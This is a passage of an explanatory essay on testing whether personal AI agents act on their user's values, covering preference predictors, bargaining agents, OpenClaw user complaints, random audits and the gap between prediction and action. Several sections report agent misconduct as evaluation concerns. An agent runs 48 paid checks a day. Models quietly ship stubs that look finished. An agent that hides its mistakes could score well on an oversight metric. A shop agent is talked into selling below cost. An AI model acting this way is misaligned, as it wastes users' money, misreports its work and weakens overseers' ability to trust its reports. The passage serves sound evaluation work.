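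Only 9.3% of respondents correctly estimated how often a 70-year-old survives resuscitation outside hospital, and people who overestimated the survival rate were more likely to want resuscitation. Some of the wishes the models predicted therefore probably depend on a factual mistake. A predictor that matches these answers perfectly will reproduce the wishes that depend on the mistake, so patients should learn the survival rate before they answer.

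Families also care about more than accuracy. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of a predictor. But many thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

### Agents that bargain, buy or vote

When an agent acts for someone, that person can judge the result. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments on negotiation between agents, in which consumers who used weaker models systematically lost money. They also cite a study in which 248 people used an agent as a daily assistant for tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The user's involvement and the quality of the agent's plan affected trust and performance. But neither money nor trust shows whether the agent pursued what that particular user cared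 about.

Bargaining makes an agent's alignment hard to test because the result depends on skill as well as values. Suppose two agents negotiate separately over the engineer's job offer. Hers secures 8% more pay and one remote day a week. An agent with a stranger's profile secures 3% more pay and three remote days. If she would rather have the second deal because it lets her visit her father, her own agent won more pay but misrepresented her priorities. To detect this, the developer can ask her to rank a dozen possible deals before the bargaining begins, then have her judge the actual deals without knowing which agent made them.

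The same design works for purchases. Voting is simpler, because she can cast her own secret vote first and compare it with the agent's.

### What OpenClaw users complained about

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw. A language model labelled each post with the main value at stake, whether using the agent had met that value and, where possible, the outcome. The most common of the 21 values were autonomy, dependability and affordability. These mostly concern how users want an agent to work for them, not how they would choose between, say, family and career.

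The agent's use had met the value at stake in 54.6% of posts, but the rate varied widely with the result that users described:

| What the post described | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Whether the task succeeded | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Risk to data or systems | 1,026 | 10.7% |

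Part of this pattern comes from the categories. A post about risk describes harm that happened or seemed likely, so it will rarely describe a value that using the agent fulfilled. The people who post on Reddit may also be unusually enthusiastic or annoyed. Because Ma and colleagues counted posts rather than people and had no independent record of what the agents did, their study can't show whether an agent matched any individual's priorities.

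A test of final decisions alone would miss problems that users have reported. One user found that the agent had been running 48 paid checks a day just to see whether anything was scheduled. Another warned that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", leaving a task that looked finished but wasn't. The engineer's agent could choose the right nurse and still spend too much or open medical files that she wanted to keep private. The test set should therefore include decisions about what the agent may spend, what it may read and when it must ask.

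### Corrections, vetoes and regret

Once an agent is in use, the engineer's reactions provide more data. A correction is the most informative, because it shows what the agent did and what she wanted instead. A veto shows only that she rejected the agent's choice. Her regret depends partly on how things turned out. She may regret the city job because the company went bankrupt, even if she would take it again knowing only what she knew then. The developer should ask whether she would decide differently with the same information.

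All three reactions require her to notice the decision. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 small decisions in a month, 100 of them against her wishes. If she notices and corrects 30, the agent appears from the log to have been right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. The next version makes only 80 such mistakes but explains its decisions more clearly, so she notices and corrects 60, twice as many as before, even though the agent has improved.

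The mistakes she notices are also not typical of all the agent's mistakes. She will see an unwanted parcel at the door, but she may never learn that the agent declined an invitation she would have accepted. Even when she notices a decision, leaving it alone is easier than reversing it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* describes an experiment on organ donation in which people were more likely to be donors if that was the default than if they had to sign up. An agent's decision is also a default, so her silence is only weak evidence that she approves.

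Some proposed scores make this problem worse. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, suggest scoring personal agents with

AOI = U − λP

where AOI stands for Agentic Oversight Index, U is the net value the agent delivers, P is the burden of overseeing it and λ is the weight on that burden. The burden includes how often the user intervenes and how long they spend supervising. That is a real cost, as the OpenClaw posts show. But if developers measure value mainly by how satisfied users feel, an agent that hides its mistakes will do well on both terms.

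A random audit avoids much of this bias. The developer draws 50 decisions at random from a complete log, which must include messages the agent ignored and options it filtered out. The engineer sees the facts of each case but not what the agent did, and decides for herself. If she disagrees with the agent on five, the estimated rate of disagreement is 10%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 22%. Some of those disagreements will come from her own inconsistency. The developer can audit expensive or irreversible decisions more often, as long as the overall estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

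Corrections can also improve the agent, but then they are no longer held-out answers. The developer should score each decision before the agent learns from the correction.

### Why matching answers is not enough

A high match rate shows that the agent can predict the engineer's answers, but not that it will use them when it acts. A test question presents the decision and usually includes the relevant facts, whereas in ordinary work the agent has to notice the decision and find the facts itself. For example, if the developer asks whether the engineer would miss a conference to be with her father during his operation, the agent may correctly answer yes. A month later, it may book her flight to the conference without checking the date of the operation.

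Other people may also persuade the agent to act against the information it has. Wheeler and colleagues cite an agent that ran a small shop for a month. It priced some items below cost, and customers easily talked it into unjustified discounts, although a language model can explain why a shop shouldn't sell at a loss. A recruiter's agent might similarly persuade the engineer's agent to give up her remote days. The company that provides the agent may also have commercial interests that conflict with hers.

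To measure the difference, the developer can present the same 50 situations in two ways. In one version, the agent answers a question about what the engineer would want. In the other, it is given a simulated inbox, calendar and bank account and has to complete a task in which the same choice arises without being pointed out. Suppose the agent answers 40 questions correctly but acts correctly in only 28 of those 40 situations. In the other 12, it predicted what she wanted but did something else, so more data about her values would probably not fix those failures. The developer would need to change how the agent plans, checks facts and responds to pressure, then repeat the test with new situations.
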